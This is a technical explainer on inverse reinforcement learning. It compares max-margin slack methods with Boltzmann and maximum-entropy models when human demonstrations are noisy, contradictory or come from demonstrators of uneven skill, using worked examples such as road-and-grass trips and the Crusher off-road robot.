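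If the first town supplies more than about twenty times as many trips as the second, the hinge loss still pulls the weight back to zero, even though every trip comes from the same driver with the same preferences. Shi and colleagues prove more generally, under mild assumptions, that when a learner is limited to a family of scoring rules, such as linear ones, a loss that isn't consistent for single decisions can't reliably find the best rule in the family for all possible data.

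### Ziebart's objection and the replies to it

Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced maximum entropy IRL, objected to margin methods on similar grounds. In a 2007 abstract, they wrote that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single policy is much better than all the others, which they expected to happen often with noisy behaviour. In their 2008 paper, they wrote instead that the drawbacks arise when no reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They neither stated the problem as a theorem nor explained exactly what goes wrong.

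The consistency results offer an explanation, at least for the 2007 version. When several options are nearly as good as the best one, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator spreads their choices and no option gets a majority. Minimizing a hinge loss with a constant margin may then score all the options equally. But Ziebart and colleagues state the objection too broadly. Two nearly equal options cause no such tie, and the ten-junction example shows that a suitable margin can handle a huge number of nearly equal routes.

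Defenders of slack can therefore point to problems with only two options, where the more common choice always has a majority unless the two are exactly even. *Learning from Failures* describes one such problem, max-margin IRL for language models, where each example is a pair of outputs, one preferred to the other, and the margin applies directly between them. Hinge loss gets the order of the two outputs right, but if each pair has its own score, it treats a 55% preference like a 95% one.

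Many users also need only the best action. Ratliff and colleagues designed MMP to copy behaviour, which doesn't require knowing exactly how much better the best route is than the others. Ignoring that information can even help. With two options, log loss estimates the full probability, while hinge loss estimates only whether it is above or below one half. In the standard guarantees that Nowak-Vila and colleagues cite in the 2020 paper, the excess error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for hinge loss and n^(−1/4) for log loss, where n is the number of examples. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 4 times as much data with hinge loss and 16 times as much with log loss. These are worst-case bounds, and log loss does better when there is little noise.

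Another defence is that consistency assumes the scores can take any values, whereas a linear reward restricts them. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (2013) describes data that a linear rule can label perfectly. On these data, the error went to zero with the strongest-rival hinge loss but stayed above a fixed level with a supposedly consistent loss adapted from LogitBoost. This is a good reason not to choose a loss by consistency alone. In IRL, however, such data would come from demonstrators who always choose the best option under some linear reward, so the result is weak evidence about people who make mistakes.

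Slack is least useful when someone needs to know how likely a choice is. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to warn drivers about traffic on their probable route without asking where they were going. Such a system must distinguish a road that a driver takes 60% of the time from one they take 99% of the time, but the hinge loss gives both the same margin over the alternatives.

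## What does each method do when demonstrations contradict one another?

When a demonstrator behaves differently in similar situations, hinge loss ranks the more common behaviour first, while a Boltzmann model reproduces the mixture. Both methods can also go wrong when no reward would make the planner choose the demonstrated behaviour.

### Ten trips over road and grass

Suppose someone drives an off-road vehicle between the same two points ten times. On six trips they stay on the road, crossing 10 squares of it. On the other four they cut the corner, crossing 2 squares of road and 6 of grass. Nothing in the record explains why the routes differ. The calculation is the same whether one driver made all ten trips or ten equally skilled drivers made one each.

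Let k be the total reward of the road route minus that of the grass route. With a margin of 1, the average hinge loss for k between 0 and 1 is

0.6(1 − k) + 0.4(1 + k) = 1 − 0.2k

which is lowest at k = 1. In the Boltzmann model, the odds of road against grass are exp(βk). They match the record when βk = ln(6/4) = 0.41.

| | Road squares per trip | Grass squares per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten demonstrations | 6.8 | 2.4 |
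| Best route under the hinge reward | 10 | 0 |
| Best route under the Boltzmann reward | 10 | 0 |
| Routes drawn at random from the Boltzmann model | 6.8 | 2.4 |

An ordinary planner takes the road every time under either reward. The robot reproduces the driver's mix of routes only if it also picks routes at random, using the Boltzmann model's probabilities.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, repeats a 2010 objection that margin methods assume the demonstration scores clearly higher than every alternative. Slack variables partly address this objection by allowing the four grass trips to score lower than an alternative.

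The size of the lead matters on other maps. Suppose the rest of the data fixes the penalty for a road square at 0.1. At β = 1, the penalty for a grass square is then 0.30 under the hinge reward and 0.20 under the Boltzmann reward. On a new map, the driver can choose between 10 squares of road and a shortcut with 2 squares of road and 3 of grass. The road's total penalty is 1.0 under both rewards. The shortcut's is 1.1 under the hinge reward and 0.8 under the Boltzmann reward, so the hinge planner takes the road and the Boltzmann planner takes the shortcut.

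With hinge loss, the learned lead also changes abruptly when the record is nearly even. With five trips of each kind, every lead from −1 to 1 gives the same loss, and the penalty on large weights picks 0. With four road trips and six grass trips, the lead is −1. The Boltzmann lead changes more gradually, from 0.41 with six road trips out of ten to 0 with five and −0.41 with four. A driver who takes the road 60% of the time in the long run has about a 17% chance of taking the grass on most of ten trips. Both learners then rank the routes wrongly, and the hinge learner does so by the full margin of 1.

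### When is the mixture worth copying?

Contradictory demonstrations may be good decisions based on information missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure and the data set omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors are making mistakes.

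The four grass trips could have a similar explanation, such as firm ground on four mornings and mud on the other six. The 60/40 mixture would then be a good forecast of traffic on the grass, but a poor guide for a robot that can't see the mud. A robot that picks randomly with these probabilities would match the driver's choice on only 52% of mornings (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always takes the road would match it on 60%. To do better than that, the robot needs to know whether the ground is muddy.

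If the driver took the grass by mistake, a robot that picks routes at random with the learned probabilities repeats the mistake equally often. When the road is better by Δ, the robot loses 0.4Δ per trip on average, exactly as much as the driver did, because matching the driver's feature counts guarantees equal value but no improvement. An ordinary planner that maximizes the same learned reward always takes the road and loses nothing.

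We can't tell from the demonstrations alone which explanation is right, but Benac and colleagues offer a way to measure how much context would have to be missing. They first fit a maximum causal entropy model to all the trajectories, then freeze its reward and add a separate adjustment for each trajectory, penalized by its size. In a simulated task where a hidden variable determined whether to turn left or right, the first model predicted 67.9% of actions correctly where the routes split and nearly 100% elsewhere. The adjustments raised accuracy where the routes split to 99.6%.

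Benac and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all the recorded variables, the ordinary model matched 63% of clinicians' actions and the adjusted model matched 89%. The average adjustment was 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the model used only the time. But they assume that the clinicians were nearly optimal, and a large enough adjustment can explain any sequence of actions, including a series of mistakes. The better fit therefore can't show that the clinicians had good reasons.

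### Demonstrations that no reward can explain

Each of the ten trips, taken alone, is the best route under some reward. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, describe a harder case, which they call an unachievable example. No cost function that uses the available features would lead the robot's planner to reproduce it. (A cost is a negative reward.) In one of their examples, a person goes left around a large obstacle when going right would have been slightly shorter.

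Another example is the earlier walk across open grass, which took twelve squares where ten would have been enough. MMP keeps lowering the cost of grass to reduce the slack, but many planners require positive costs, so the cost never reaches zero, where the two paths would be equally good.

These demonstrations can outweigh sensible ones. In the road-and-grass example with linear slack, raising the cost of a grass square by one unit increases the slack of each grass trip by 6 and reduces the slack of each road trip by 6, until the road leads by the full margin. With six road trips and four grass trips, the net reduction is 12. Each twelve-square walk elsewhere on the map adds 2, so seven of them add 14, which is enough to push the cost of grass towards zero. The planner then cuts across the grass, although most of the trips between those two points used the road and none of the seven walks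 involved a choice between road and grass.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a general form of this problem, in which the learner can't represent the expert's policy. It criticises much of imitation learning theory for assuming that this doesn't happen.

### Balanced gradients

One repair changes the update. Let U₊ be the planned path's count of squares of each kind, and U₋ the demonstration's count. The ordinary update changes costs in proportion to U₊ − U₋. The balanced update uses

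U₊/N₊ − U₋/N₋

where N₊ and N₋ are the total numbers of squares. For the long walk over grass, the ordinary update is 10 − 12 = −2, and the balanced one is 10/10 − 12/12 = 0.

Silver and colleagues illustrate the effect on a map with three demonstrations, one of them unachievable. Balancing raised the planner's cost for grass about 12% above its value under the ordinary update, which let the planner reproduce a second demonstration it had previously failed to match.

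The change is safe only if the balanced update still points roughly the same way as the ordinary one. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues divide each set of counts by its Euclidean length instead of its total. They prove that the resulting update has a positive inner product with the ordinary one, except when the two paths cross the same terrain in the same proportions. The theorem is false for totals, although Silver and colleagues state it in that form. Suppose the demonstration crosses 9 squares of road and 1 of grass, and the planned path crosses 7 squares of road and no grass. The ordinary update is −2 for road and −1 for grass. The balanced update is +0.1 and −0.1, so the inner product is −0.1. The proof by Silver and colleagues uses a relation between the totals that holds only when the counts are proportional. The mistake may not matter much in practice, since Ratliff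 and colleagues report similar results with both versions.

The best evidence that balancing corrects for human error comes from two experiments by Silver and colleagues on overhead maps. When they trained on paths that a planner had generated from a known cost function, so every path was achievable, the balanced and ordinary updates performed about equally well. When they trained on paths drawn by people, the balanced update did significantly better. It also did better on demonstrations recorded while operators drove a robot by remote control.

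### Corridor constraints

Balancing helps with paths that are too long overall, but people also make small local errors, such as passing slightly too close to a tree. The second repair treats a demonstration as a rough indication of where the best path lies. The learner draws a corridor around it and uses the best path inside the corridor as the demonstration. With the notation used earlier, slack becomes

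ζᵢ = max [w·μ(π) + mᵢ(π)] − max w·μ(π′)

where π runs over all policies and π′ only over those that stay in the corridor. The learner chooses π′ again whenever the reward changes. In an illustration by Silver and colleagues, two demonstrations passed a little too close to trees, which kept the cost of trees too low for the planner to match one of them. With corridors, trees cost about three times as much on average, and the planner matched it.

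The objective is no longer convex, though, because the formula subtracts one maximum from another. Suppose a corridor contains one path over 10 squares of gravel and another over 10 squares of sand, while a path outside it crosses 5 squares of gravel and 4 of sand. If gravel costs 1 and sand costs 3, the gravel path costs 10 and the outside path 17. Swapping the costs makes the sand path cost 10 and the outside path 19. Ignoring the margin, the slack is zero in both cases. Halfway between, with both costs at 2, the outside path costs 18 and both corridor paths cost 20, so the slack is 2. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The learner may therefore settle on either explanation, depending on where it starts. Silver and colleagues and Ratliff and colleagues both report that the non-convexity caused no trouble once they had more than a few demonstrations.

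Too wide a corridor removes the information in the demonstration. If it covered the whole map, the best path inside it would be the best path anywhere, and without a margin every reward would have zero slack. Experiments by Silver and colleagues support this. They measured validation loss, which is 0 when the planned path follows a held-out demonstration exactly and approaches 1 when the path is far from it. On overhead maps, narrow corridors reduced the loss compared with no corridor, and the benefit disappeared as the corridors got wider. The pattern was the same with data from the robot's own sensors, but the effect was small. The plotted losses for widths up to about 180 centimetres all lie between 0.588 and 0.604.

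People's detours are still a problem in more recent work on off-road driving. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of assigning costs to terrain and found that planned paths were on average only 81% to 92% as long as the ones people had driven. They attribute this to drivers' "satisficing", or settling for a route that is good enough. Their own method avoids IRL. It trains a network to recognise a narrow band around each recorded track and treats the rest of the map as unknown rather than bad. But the network learned little about terrain from the band alone. Its scores for heavily used routes and rarely used alternatives differed by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding map data and laser measurements of the ground widened the gap to 0.200.

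### Using slack to find contradictions

Slack can also help identify demonstrations that don't fit. Silver and colleagues divide a recorded drive into time steps and treat the rest of the drive from each step as a separate demonstration. Suppose a driver heads into a dead end, sees it and turns back. A demonstration that starts before the turn includes a pointless detour, although the driver planned to go straight on at that moment. Such a demonstration can have far more slack than the others.

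Their filter fits a cost function to a single drive and removes the steps whose slack is a statistical outlier. This fit allows a more complicated cost function than the final one, so that a large slack is less likely to mean that the function was too simple. In one test, the filter removed about 10% of the steps. The fit to the other 90% improved, as one would expect, and performance on separate validation drives improved slightly.

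Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a high slack may come from the robot's sensors or planner rather than a mistake by the driver, and they suggest that an expert look at the removed steps. They also argue against removing every imperfect demonstration, because that would discard much of the training data.

### Results on the Crusher robot

The group developed these repairs for Crusher, a six-wheeled autonomous off-road vehicle. It used LEARCH, a version of MMP that can learn nonlinear costs. In one comparison on satellite images, the learned cost map had a validation loss of 0.551, which is 18% lower than the 0.675 for a map designed by engineers. Silver and colleagues give the figure as 23%, which seems to be how much higher the engineers' loss was.

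Crusher then drove two courses with each kind of map. With the learned maps, it travelled 2% to 3% farther but crossed easier terrain. The total traversal cost, according to its onboard sensors, was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. At a third site, drawing example paths for a learned map took 12 minutes, compared with an hour to classify the terrain and tune the costs by hand.

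A second set of trials, covering more than 150 kilometres, tested costs learned from about 3 kilometres of remote-controlled driving. These costs were for the onboard sensors, for which engineers had already spent years tuning their own costs. The choice of planner used in learning made a large difference. Crusher's short-range planner accounts for limits on how the vehicle can turn, but its long-range planner does not. Costs learned with the long-range planner made Crusher drive too aggressively, and safety operators had to stop it twice as often as with the engineers' costs (0.054 stops per trial against 0.027).

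The short-range planner considers only a few manoeuvres at a time, so it often can't reproduce what a person did. The team therefore replaced each piece of driving with the most similar plan the planner could produce, and learned costs from these replacements. With those costs, the rate was 0.030, not significantly different from the engineers', and Crusher drove faster and reversed less.

The Crusher trials show that the repaired method works in the field, but not how much the repairs contributed, because the trials compared it only with hand-designed costs. The evidence that slack alone was not enough comes from the offline tests of balancing and corridors.

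### The same long path in a Boltzmann model

A Boltzmann model over whole paths can cope with a needlessly long path because it compares the demonstration with an average over all the alternatives, many of which are longer still. Suppose a person takes twelve moves to reach a destination ten squares straight ahead on open grass, where every square costs c and each move is to one of four neighbouring squares. There is 1 path of ten moves, 140 of twelve and 7,685 of fourteen, including paths that double back.

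If the model includes only these three lengths, it expects twelve moves on average when ten and fourteen are equally likely. At β = 1, this means

exp(−10c) = 7,685 exp(−14c)

which gives c = ln(7,685)/4 = 2.24. Including all the longer paths raises c to about 2.40. Under the ordinary MMP update, the same walk would push c towards zero. The Boltzmann model instead explains the two extra moves by the large number of ways to take a slightly longer path.

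The cost can't fall to zero in this model, because the normaliser would become infinite. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative, since a path can loop forever. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, cites a condition under which the normaliser is guaranteed to be finite, which is that the values of exp(−βc) for the moves available at each place sum to less than one. With four moves and β = 1, this requires each square to cost more than ln 4, or about 1.39. As c falls towards this value on unbounded ground, the expected path length grows without limit, so any demonstrated average above ten moves has a matching cost.

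The drawback is that the learned cost depends on which paths the model includes. Researchers don't observe which routes a person considered, so models built on a list of paths can give biased estimates, as Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) warn in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*. Oyama found, however, that a model fitted and predicted pedestrians' routes better with a maximum number of steps per journey than without one, because the limit excluded large detours and endless loops.

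If the limit is too tight, however, the Boltzmann model fails in the same way as slack. Suppose only two paths exist, one across ten squares of grass and the other across twelve, and the person always takes the longer one. If each square costs c and β = 1, the model gives the longer path a probability of 1/(1 + exp(2c)), which is 12% at c = 1, 50% at c = 0 and 88% at c = −1. The fit keeps improving as the cost falls, so a learner that must keep costs positive ends up at the lowest value allowed. If the person took the longer path on only three trips out of ten, the estimated cost would be 0.42. But when the person takes it every time, a Gaussian prior centred on zero keeps the estimate finite but still negative, which would mean that the person enjoys crossing grass.

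## What does each method do when demonstrators differ in skill?

When most demonstrators are unskilled, averaging their behaviour can reverse the preference a learner infers. Suppose an expert and three novices each choose between two actions the same number of times. The expert picks the better action 95% of the time, and the novices each pick it 30% of the time. Together, they pick it (0.95 + 3 × 0.30)/4, or about 46%, of the time.

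If the demonstrators' choices are pooled, both methods learn the wrong preference. With a margin of 1, hinge loss gives the worse action a lead of 1, and a Boltzmann model with a single β gives it a lead of 0.15/β. If the designer already knows who the expert is, MMP can correct for this, because its weights bᵢ let some demonstrations count more than others. Here, counting each of the expert's choices one and a half times would be enough. Working out who the expert is from the choices is harder.

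### A separate β for each demonstrator

A Boltzmann model can give each demonstrator i their own βᵢ ≥ 0 while assuming that everyone has the same reward. If the better of two actions has a reward k higher than the other, demonstrator i picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βᵢk)).

If k is positive, this probability is at least one half for everyone. The model can match the expert exactly, but its closest fit to a novice's 30% is 50%, which it reaches when β is zero. If k is negative, the model matches the novices exactly and treats the expert's choices as random. The table gives the average log-likelihood of one round, in which each person makes one choice.

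| Model | Expert | Each novice | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One β, worse action preferred | −0.764 | −0.666 | −2.761 |
| Separate βs, better action preferred | −0.199 | −0.693 | −2.278 |
| Separate βs, worse action preferred | −0.693 | −0.611 | −2.526 |

The best fit with the correct preference has a higher log-likelihood than the best fit with the wrong one, by about 0.25 per round. After 20 typical rounds, it is about 140 times as likely.

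How much a person adds to the side they favour depends on how far their choices differ from coin tosses. For someone who picks the better action with frequency p, the gain in log-likelihood per choice is

v(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.49 for the expert and 0.08 for a novice. The expert therefore narrowly outweighs six novices, but a seventh would reverse the preference. With pooled choices, the expert outweighs only two novices.

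The model infers the right preference even though it wrongly describes the novices as random, when they pick the worse action 70% of the time. This depends on the ban on negative βs. Without the ban, the model could fit all four people perfectly under either preference, with the expert reliably seeking the better action under one and reliably avoiding it under the other. The self-defeating planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof creates the same ambiguity.

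The likelihood also has two peaks, and a learner that improves its estimate step by step can stop at the lower one. If it first fits the reward with equal βs, its initial estimate gives the worse action a higher reward. It then improves the fit by raising the novices' βs and lowering the expert's to zero, and stops at a log-likelihood of −2.526. Starting from several different rewards and keeping the result with the highest likelihood avoids this.

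### Why slack cannot learn the weights

Suppose an MMP learner could choose each demonstrator's weight along with the reward. If bₖ is the weight of demonstrator k and ζ̄ₖ is their average slack, the learner minimises

Σ bₖζ̄ₖ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Slack is never negative, so the learner can make the sum zero by setting every bₖ to zero. The remaining penalty then pushes the reward weights to zero too, so the learner learns nothing from any demonstrator.

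Requiring the weights to add up to one prevents this, but it puts all the weight on the demonstrator with the least slack, because that minimizes the weighted average of the slacks. In the example, a lead of 1 for the better action gives the expert an average slack of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. No reward can bring a novice's average slack below 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the expert gets all the weight and the learner finds the correct preference.

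That result is partly luck, because the rule favours demonstrators whose choices are easy to fit, whether or not they are skilled. Someone who always picks the worse action has no slack under a reward that ranks that action higher. Someone with only one recorded choice also has no slack under some reward, because a single choice can always be fitted. Either of them would take all the weight from the expert.

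In a Boltzmann model, the normaliser prevents the collapse. When the better action leads by 1, the expert's average regret is 0.05, and the average log loss is

0.05β + ln(1 + exp(−β))

The first term rises with β and the second falls. Their sum, the loss, is lowest at β = 2.94, where it is 0.199, compared with 0.693 at β = 0 and 0.500 at β = 10. For a novice with an average regret of 0.7, the loss is lowest at β = 0. At that value, the novice's choices don't affect the learned reward, but each still adds ln 2 to the loss, whereas ignoring a demonstrator adds nothing to a slack learner's loss.

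A designer could add a similar penalty to the slack objective, such as −ln bₖ for each demonstrator. The best weight is then 1/ζ̄ₖ, and in the example the total loss is 2.71 with the correct preference and 3.11 with the wrong one. But this term is itself a normaliser, the one the objective would contain if shortfalls followed an exponential distribution with rate bₖ. It also gives infinite weight to anyone with zero slack, so the person with a single recorded choice still determines the result.

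The closest margin methods that learn whom to trust come from classification. Dekel and Shamir, in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, adapted the support vector machine, a standard margin-based classifier, to reduce the influence of incompetent or malicious teachers. It needs neither prior information about the teachers nor several labels for the same example. Tian and Zhu, in *Max-Margin Majority Voting for Learning from Crowds*, combine labels from many web workers. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, each possible label's score is the total weight of the workers who chose it, and the method looks for the weights and true labels that give the true labels the widest margin over the alternatives. Because these weights help create the margin, setting them all to zero would not help, whereas the weights in the MMP objective only scale the penalty for missing the margin.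 Neither method infers a reward or uses a planner, and voting needs several people to label the same item, while demonstrators may never face the same situation.

### What separate βs require

The data must identify which demonstrator made each choice. Without those labels, the example shows only that the better action was chosen 46% of the time, with no evidence that any of the demonstrators is an expert.

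Estimating each person's β also requires enough choices from that person. With only one choice each, the best-fitting β is infinite for everyone who agrees with the proposed preference and zero for everyone else. Each disagreement then lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, so the method becomes a majority vote. In the example, the vote would favour the better action 21% of the time, favour the worse one 37% of the time, and otherwise tie. A prior that makes very high βs unlikely can limit the overconfidence, but it can't identify the expert from one choice.

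The demonstrators must also share a reward. If the three novices prefer the other action, the model still assigns them a β of zero and treats their preference as noise. Their choices would be identical to those of people who want what the expert wants but keep making mistakes.

Finally, at least one demonstrator has to be reliable enough to outweigh those who are consistently wrong. Suppose the novices pick the better action only 10% of the time. Each then contributes 0.37 to the wrong preference, so two of them outweigh the expert. A demonstrator who always picks the worse action contributes ln 2, or 0.69, which is enough to outweigh the expert without help. The likelihood gives more weight to consistent demonstrators, but consistency is evidence of skill only if consistent people are usually right.

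Kim and colleagues prove a related result for maximum entropy models whose βs are fixed in advance. In their example, one demonstrator nearly always picks the better of two actions and m others always pick the worse one. Whatever positive βs the designer assigns, a large enough m makes the learned reward higher for the worse action. If the good demonstrator has a β of 5 and the others have a β of 1, thirteen of the others are enough to give the worse action a lead of at least 0.5 out of a possible 1. The proof doesn't cover methods that estimate β from the data, but in this example estimation makes the problem worse. A designer who distrusts the others can give them a β close to zero, while estimating β from the data would rate them as perfectly reliable.

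### Learning one β for everybody

Ramachandran and Amir treated β as known, but in 2015 Choi and Kim inferred it along with the reward. Their hierarchical Bayesian IRL method gives β a gamma prior, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and searches for the jointly most probable reward and β. It also learns the mean and spread of the prior on rewards instead of fixing them.

The experiment tested hierarchical Bayesian IRL, which learns β, on a 24-by-24 grid with 240 demonstrations of 48 steps each and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One kind picked at random among all actions whose value was within a set margin of the best, and the other planned only a few steps ahead. With the first kind, ordinary Bayesian IRL with β fixed at 1 did best at one intermediate margin and worse at smaller or larger ones. The hierarchical version had lower regret at every margin. It also beat the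 fixed version with the short-sighted demonstrators, although no method learned a better policy than those demonstrators used. Because the hierarchical version also learned the prior on rewards, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from learning β.

Choi and Kim then tested their method on 1,861 trips by 20 taxis in San Francisco, where it predicted drivers' turns and routes more accurately than the version with a fixed β. But it used one β for all 20 taxis, so the test provides no evidence about separating good drivers from bad ones. In the expert-and-novices example, a method like this would learn that the group is unreliable but still rank the worse action higher. Bajgar and colleagues noted in 2026 that most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to set β, and left estimating it to future work.

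### Estimating each person's skill and bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate a separate β for each demonstrator in a method called IRLEED. It also estimates a bias εᵢ, which is the difference between the true reward weights w and the weights that demonstrator i seems to act on. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a path τ is

Pᵢ(τ) ∝ exp(βᵢ(w + εᵢ)·μ(τ))

IRLEED updates the shared weights w as maximum entropy IRL does, except that it multiplies each demonstrator's contribution by βᵢ. A demonstrator with a βᵢ near zero has almost no influence on w. IRLEED raises βᵢ if the demonstrator's behaviour earns more than the model predicts under the reward they seem to be pursuing, and lowers βᵢ if the behaviour earns less.

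The bias term can describe novices who prefer the worse action, which a β of zero can't do. But it is so flexible that the data no longer determine the shared reward. In the two-action example, the model can fit all four people perfectly for any shared lead k by adjusting their biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the model could learn a shared reward of zero and a completely different bias for each person, and they discourage this with a penalty on large biases. The penalty, rather than the likelihood, then determines how much each person's choices affect k. If β is 1 for everyone and the penalty is very light, the best k is the average of the leads that the four people seem to act on, which are 2.94 for one person and −0.85 for each of the other three. The average is 0.10, which has the correct sign, but a fourth novice would make it negative.

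Ordinary maximum entropy IRL only matches the average demonstrator, so on the pooled choices its policy picks the better action 46% of the time. A planner that maximises the same learned reward would never pick the better action. Beliaev and Pedarsani state that the average demonstrator can't outperform the Boltzmann policy for the true reward. This is wrong if the demonstrators are unbiased and their βs are above 1, the β of that policy.

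The grid experiments with IRLEED used five simulated demonstrators, with 40 trajectories each, in 121 combinations of noise and bias. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, and the advantage was largest when demonstrators acted consistently on a biased reward. The test conditions were favourable to IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators followed its own error model. In these tests, IRLEED fitted the shared reward before updating the βs and biases. In the expert-and-novices example, that order would lead to the lower peak if the biases stayed at zero.

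For harder tasks, IRLEED adds its skill estimates to an existing method, inverse soft-Q learning (IQ). With three noisy, biased demonstrators in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ alone scored 0.68 times as much. In Cartpole, a balancing task, the figures were 1.55 and 0.97. When all the demonstrators were good, the two methods scored about the same, so estimating skill seems to do little harm when it isn't needed.

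A test with Atari games combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ. In the recordings, the human players scored higher on average than the program, with 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert. But the human recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and timing from the simulator, and every method did badly when trained on them alone. A low β in this test could therefore mean that a recording matches the learner's simulator poorly, rather than that the player was less skilled.

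In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the data came from three policies with scores of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture, but not as well as training on the best policy alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they examined the learned rewards only in the grid.

### When skill depends on the situation

One β per person assumes that someone is equally good at everything. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, dropped this assumption in a predecessor of IRLEED that copies actions without learning a reward. Each state has a list of numbers for the skills it calls for, and each demonstrator has a matching list for their abilities. The two lists together give an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1, and the probability of an action is

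ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions)

The method learns both lists and the best policy from demonstrations labelled with the demonstrators' names. In tests that included robot control and chess endgames, it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average.

The same behavior can still fit different combinations of expertise and best policy. If a demonstrator picks the better of two actions 95% of the time, the best policy could always pick that action, with ρ = 0.9, or pick it 95% of the time, with ρ = 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy can be recovered if the skills each state requires are known and overlap enough between states. The overlap stops the model from adjusting expertise in one state without changing it in others. The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state.

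*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets reliability differ between features of the reward, because people attend to some features and neglect others. After the first round of demonstrations, the robot asks the person to demonstrate again, paying attention to the features they seem to have neglected. The method then fits one reward to both rounds, with a separate set of per-feature βs for each. In the second round, β is high for the features the person was told to watch and low for the rest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) deals with preference data, where people choose between two outputs. It proposes giving each comparison its own β, which is lower when a language model judges that the choice probably reflects a cognitive bias.

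### Declaring skill instead of estimating it

Kim and colleagues return to something close to slack, but the designer sets it as an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret. The method keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can remove rewards from this set but never add any, so including many bad demonstrators with loose limits does no harm.

In the expert-and-novices example, Kim and colleagues' scaling of rewards keeps k between −1 and 1. If the true k is 1, the expert's regret is 0.05 and each novice's is 0.7. With these regrets as allowances, k can be anything from −0.053 to 1. The expert's allowance rules out almost all of the wrong preferences, and adding more such novices would not narrow the range.

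The learner still has to choose a reward from this range. Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy, which should be much worse than the demonstrators. They suggest random behaviour when no natural baseline is available. A random baseline would be a mistake in this example, because it picks the better action 50% of the time and the average demonstrator does so only 46% of the time. The rule would then choose k = −0.053, which is slightly wrong. With a baseline that always picks the worse action, it would choose k = 1.

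Kim and colleagues' main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, which carry a traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator understood one portal and behaved as if the others didn't exist, so nobody was good overall but the group had all the necessary knowledge. The researchers measured the regret of the truly best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this regret fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. Fitting a likelihood fails when most demonstrators consistently make the same mistake, and here 19 of the 20 ignored any given portal worth taking.

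When each new demonstrator instead understood one more portal than the last, regret fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the allowances and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL. Both comparisons gave every demonstrator the same allowance, 0.1, and the same β, 1, so they show that the allowances have an advantage over pooling, but not over a method such as IRLEED that estimates skill.

In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and produced dummy calls for the others. Kim and colleagues counted how often the learned scores ranked a correct answer above one with at most one error. On average, the scores did so 70% of the time with their method and 32% with the maximum entropy version, which is worse than the 50% expected if all scores were equal.

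In practice, the allowances may be unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Tightening too far can exclude the true reward. In the two-action example, giving even one novice the expert's allowance of 0.05 would limit k to between −0.053 and 0.071, leaving almost no preference to learn.

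## What happens when the assumed kind or amount of error is wrong?

A Boltzmann learner needs a value of β before it can infer rewards from choices, and designers usually have to guess it. A wrong guess often does less harm than one might expect, because the model multiplies β by the rewards, so a change in the scale of the learned rewards can offset the error. Assuming the wrong kind of error, such as treating a bad habit as random noise, can do much more damage.

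### Why a wrong β can be harmless

A learner that assumes the wrong β can compensate by rescaling the reward, as it did for the ten trips by motorway and main road. If the demonstrator's real inverse temperature is β_D and the learner assumes β_L, then with enough data it finds the reward

R_L = (β_D/β_L) R

If the driver's real β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, every learned difference in reward is half its real size, so the motorway's learned reward is only 0.5 higher than the main road's instead of 1.

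Halving every reward halves the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds amounts that cancel out along any path. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

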